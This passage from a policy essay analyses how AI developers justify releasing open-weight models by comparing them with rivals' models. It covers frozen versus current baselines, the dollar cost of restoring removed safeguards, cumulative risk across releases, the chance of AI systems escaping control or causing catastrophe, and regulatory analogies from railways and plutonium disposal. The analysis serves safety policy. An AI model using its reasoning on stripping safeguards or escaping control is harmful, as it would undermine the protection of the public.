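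A regulator might try dividing the $91 million between the two developers, but each share shrinks as the number of developers grows. With ten equally cheap models, each developer would be responsible for $9.1 million, which is below the $10 million limit in the earlier derivation. All ten would pass, even though attackers would be no worse off than with one model.

OpenAI's duty to stay more protective than the rival would prevent the two developers from both citing each other's models. If Plover cost $10,500 to restore, its developer could cite Kestrel, but Kestrel's developer couldn't cite Plover and would have to justify its release on other grounds. The duty prevents later models from making the capability even cheaper, but attackers can still use the first cheap model for $10,000.

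Even that protection is weaker than it looks, because measured costs are far too rough to establish a difference of $500. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, the learning rate alone could make a safeguard seem either durable or useless. The rival's restoration cost also falls after release. If $40,000 of a $50,000 cost is for computing, and computing prices halve within a year, a new model then has to exceed only $30,000. Each new model could therefore be more protective than the previous one is by then, even as the dollar cost of restoring the capability falls from one release to the next.

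### Freezing the baseline

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline included existing AI models. They warn that a shift towards including existing models can lead to a series of models that each look safe while their combined risk becomes unacceptable.

If the baseline is frozen before Kestrel and Plover are released, *A* stays at $250,000 for both. Each fails, and its developer has to answer for the full $91 million. No release can make the next one look safer, because none enters the baseline.

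OpenAI and Anthropic both compare new models with the tools of a past year, 2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic. GPT-4 was available in 2023, but even ChatGPT had not been released in 2021, so a comparison with 2023 will probably find less added risk. Anthropic also uses its 2023 baseline only to judge whether a model can replace one of the few specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

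A frozen baseline also becomes harder to measure against over time. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial approximated one by blocking all AI tools for the control group. Future researchers will have to find people who haven't already learnt laboratory methods from a chatbot, and keep them away from search engines and equipment with AI built in. Each year, they will know less about what a person could have done in 2021.

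The stronger objection is that attackers can use whatever models are already available. If Kestrel is already on thousands of computers, withholding Plover doesn't raise attackers' costs, but it does deprive legitimate users. A pre-AI baseline is better for tracking the total risk AI has added, while a post-AI baseline is better for predicting the effect of one more release. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers make clear which baseline they use. Publishing both figures would be more informative. Plover's developer would report an increase of $91 million since 2023 and no increase since last month, and readers could see that the second figure is so low only because another developer's release had already raised the risk.

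### When the total is already very high

A developer's share can be small even when the danger is extreme. Imagine several developers trying to build an AI system so powerful that it would kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The first such system decides what happens to everyone, and it has a 10% chance of being safe. With *n* developers,

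risk of catastrophe = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>).

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk, and the risk would fall by the same amount if any one of the three stopped. Their three contributions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk, although the risk would disappear if all three stopped. A rule that allowed each newcomer to add up to three points would admit the third developer even though the chance of catastrophe was already 86.4%.

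At low levels of risk, the developers' individual contributions add up to nearly the total risk. If each of three developers had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 2.97%, and each would be responsible for about a third of it. A developer's excuse that its own share is small is therefore strongest when the danger is greatest, because the disaster would then probably happen even if that developer dropped out.

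These probabilities are invented, and real developers aren't independent. They use similar methods, so a flaw in one system may be present in all of them, which would make the third developer's contribution even smaller. But a third competitor could also push the first two to hurry and take less care. The table leaves out that effect, which could easily exceed 2.88 points.

### How small increases add up

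Two developers can each justify releasing a model by pointing to the other's, even if neither model makes anything worse. A separate problem arises when a rule allows each release to be slightly more dangerous than what is already available, because the small increases can add up. Regulators might have good reasons to allow such increases, since measurements are imprecise and a tiny increase may not justify blocking a useful model.

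Suppose that a dangerous capability may cost up to 10% less to restore in a new model than in the cheapest alternative. If that cost starts at $250,000 and every release uses the whole allowance, it falls to $225,000 after the first release, $202,500 after the second, and about $46,000 after the sixteenth. Eight developers with two releases a year each would get there in one year. By interpolation from the table of expected harm, no single release adds more than $6 million a year, but together the 16 releases add over $36 million a year (author's arithmetic).

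Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water, because each company may reasonably judge its own contribution to be small. It can happen even if no company behaves worse than the others. A developer could also use it to get around the rule, since a single release at $46,000 would fail but a series of models, each slightly weaker than the last, would pass.

One remedy is to limit the total increase in expected harm since a fixed date. The combined rule outlined earlier allowed each release in the middle range to add up to $2 million of expected harm a year. If the limit for all releases together were $10 million, five models that each added the full $2 million would use it up. A sixth would have to pass the comparison test without adding any expected harm. Splitting a large increase into small ones would no longer help a developer, because the regulator would count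 all of them.

But a shared limit gives developers a new reason to hurry, since the first five would use up the allowance. A regulator could give each developer a share in advance, but that would favour established companies over newcomers. Someone also has to track the total. A company that writes its own safety framework can limit the risk it adds, but it can't stop a rival from using up the rest. Alaga and Chen ask developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high, which for open weights means preparing before release.

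### What a company must know about its rival

Before lowering its safeguards, a company has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that the change would not meaningfully increase the total risk. If it is 90% sure of each, and the possible errors are independent, it can be only 73% sure of all three. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can be even that confident. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still unsure whether its own model had passed the threshold for stronger protections, and applied them as a precaution.

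Safeguards are hardest to assess in closed models. Outsiders can see how such a model responds, but not what its developer filtered from the training data or how the developer watches for misuse. A developer may therefore easily underestimate a rival's safeguards. Companies could reduce this problem by testing one another's models, as they have occasionally done.

A developer can measure *R* for a rival's open-weight model by attacking it. As with GLM-5.2, though, the rival may overstate what its model can do, so developers who want to use the rule honestly should check the model's capability at least as carefully as its safeguards.

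A developer that assesses its rival correctly may still add risk by matching it, because attackers can only choose among the routes they know about. Suppose that 1,000 people want some capability, and an obscure model provides it for $10,000. Only 100 of them have heard of that model. The other 900 know only a famous one, where restoring the capability costs $250,000. If the famous model's developer lets that cost fall to $10,000, the comparison test shows no change, because the cheapest route still costs $10,000. But 900 people can now get the capability for $10,000 instead of $250,000. Williams and colleagues question whether attackers always know about the riskier model or can easily switch to it. They also think a second weak model would probably offer some extra help when combined with the first.

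Accidents depend much more directly on the number of users than misuse does. If a chatbot's bad medical advice seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, a small company with a million users causes ten such cases a year. If a company with 300 million users lowers its standards to the same level, it causes 3,000. The small company's failings don't justify the larger company's, because the 300 million people weren't using the small company's product. Losing control of an AI system is more like an accident than misuse in this respect. Two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping control carry nearly twice the risk of one, as Williams and colleagues point out, and escaped models might also interact unpredictably.

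A company then has to decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase in risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If lowering its safeguards raised the yearly chance of an event that kills 5,000 people from 1% to 1.1%, expected deaths would rise by five a year. The published framework gives no way to tell whether that increase is meaningful.

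### Whether one developer's restraint achieves anything

Anthropic defends its new policy by pointing to a collective-action problem, in which each developer's choice has little effect unless others make the same one. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

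Two developers' choices about restoration costs have four possible results. The figures again show expected harm per year, assuming no cheaper route is available elsewhere.

| | Rival's *R* is $10,000 | Rival's *R* is $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Own *R* is $10,000** | $100 million | $100 million |
| **Own *R* is $250,000** | $100 million | $9 million |

Anthropic's argument holds in the first column. When the capability can be restored in a rival's model for $10,000, a stronger safeguard costs the developer money and prevents no harm, at least from attackers who know about both models. In the second column, the same safeguard prevents $91 million of harm. The table therefore supports a promise to adopt the safeguard if the other developer does better than it supports abandoning safeguards. If a strong safeguard costs each developer $3 million a year, two would cost $6 million and prevent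 $91 million of harm, but neither developer wants to pay without some assurance that the other will too.

Anthropic has made some promises of this form, though it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether their conditions are met. Such promises also depend on trust, and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic made future coordination harder, both between AI companies and with governments, by going back on its earlier commitments. A rival that doubts Anthropic will keep its promises may expect to end up in the first column and act accordingly.

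The first column also applies only to capabilities that a cheap model already provides. For a new capability, the first developer to release weights determines how much it costs to obtain, so restraint by a leading open-weight developer can still matter a great deal.

Companies sometimes hold back on their own. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November, to improve its security and safeguards first. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it pauses training or holds back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards. Neither company said its delay depended on what rivals did. But Anthropic's delay is only six weeks or a little more, and these are closed models that each company can release later. These examples show that a company will accept a short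 delay alone, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a release for good.

A common threshold would remove the need for such promises, because each developer would know that the others had to meet it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Amodei proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve AI, and measures to control the pace of development. As Mathur describes the plan, regulators could block a model's release or even its training if they judged the risk unacceptable. Because this standard is absolute, a developer could not justify a release by pointing to a rival's weak safeguards.

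A fixed threshold set by a government would bind only the developers within its reach. Suppose American companies had to ensure that restoring a dangerous capability cost at least $250,000, while a foreign developer published an equally capable model in which it cost $10,000. Attackers would use the foreign model, and the American companies would have reason to complain. Their government could still keep the threshold for capabilities that the foreign model lacked, and use the rule to seek agreement abroad. It would have more trouble negotiating that agreement if its own companies could abandon the standard as soon as another developer did.

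### Railways and plutonium

Other industries also judge new risks by comparison, without letting the worst operator set the standard. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". Under the definition Williams and colleagues quote, a new system "must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art".

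An equivalent rule for open-weight models would compare a new model with the best protected model that has the same capability, instead of the one that is cheapest to misuse. Suppose five models have restoration costs of $10,000, $50,000, $80,000, $120,000 and $250,000. A sixth model would pass the comparison test with a restoration cost of $10,000, but a rule like GAMAB would require $250,000. If the sixth model's restoration cost were $300,000, that would become the new reference. The standard could rise but not fall, as long as the regulator adjusted the figures for cheaper computing and newly discovered attacks.

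The airline analogy is imperfect in a way that favours the AI companies. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. But an airline's safety measures protect its passengers whatever its competitors do, whereas an attacker can choose the least protected AI model. The rule modelled on GAMAB would therefore have little immediate effect where a weakly protected model already has the capability. It would be useful for keeping the standard high for capabilities that no weakly protected model has yet.

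Plutonium disposal is closer to the problem of restoration. In 1994 the US National Academies proposed a "spent fuel standard" for disposing of surplus weapons plutonium. It requires that recovering the plutonium for use in weapons be roughly as hard as recovering it from the spent fuel of commercial reactors. The standard is almost purely a comparison test. The world already has a great deal of spent fuel, so making the surplus much harder to recover than that would do little to stop someone who could use spent fuel instead.

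Spent fuel is a more stable reference than a rival's model because the people disposing of plutonium can't make it easier to extract from existing spent fuel. In AI, each new open-weight model can become the cheap alternative that developers cite to justify releasing the next one. Spent fuel does become less radioactive with age, and therefore safer for a thief to handle, but this happens over decades and at a rate that physicists can predict. A regulator could do something similar for AI by comparing new models with a fixed list of older ones that are already widely available, and recalculating their restoration costs each year as computing gets cheaper. Adding a model to the list would be a public decision, and the regulator could refuse to add one that should never have been released.
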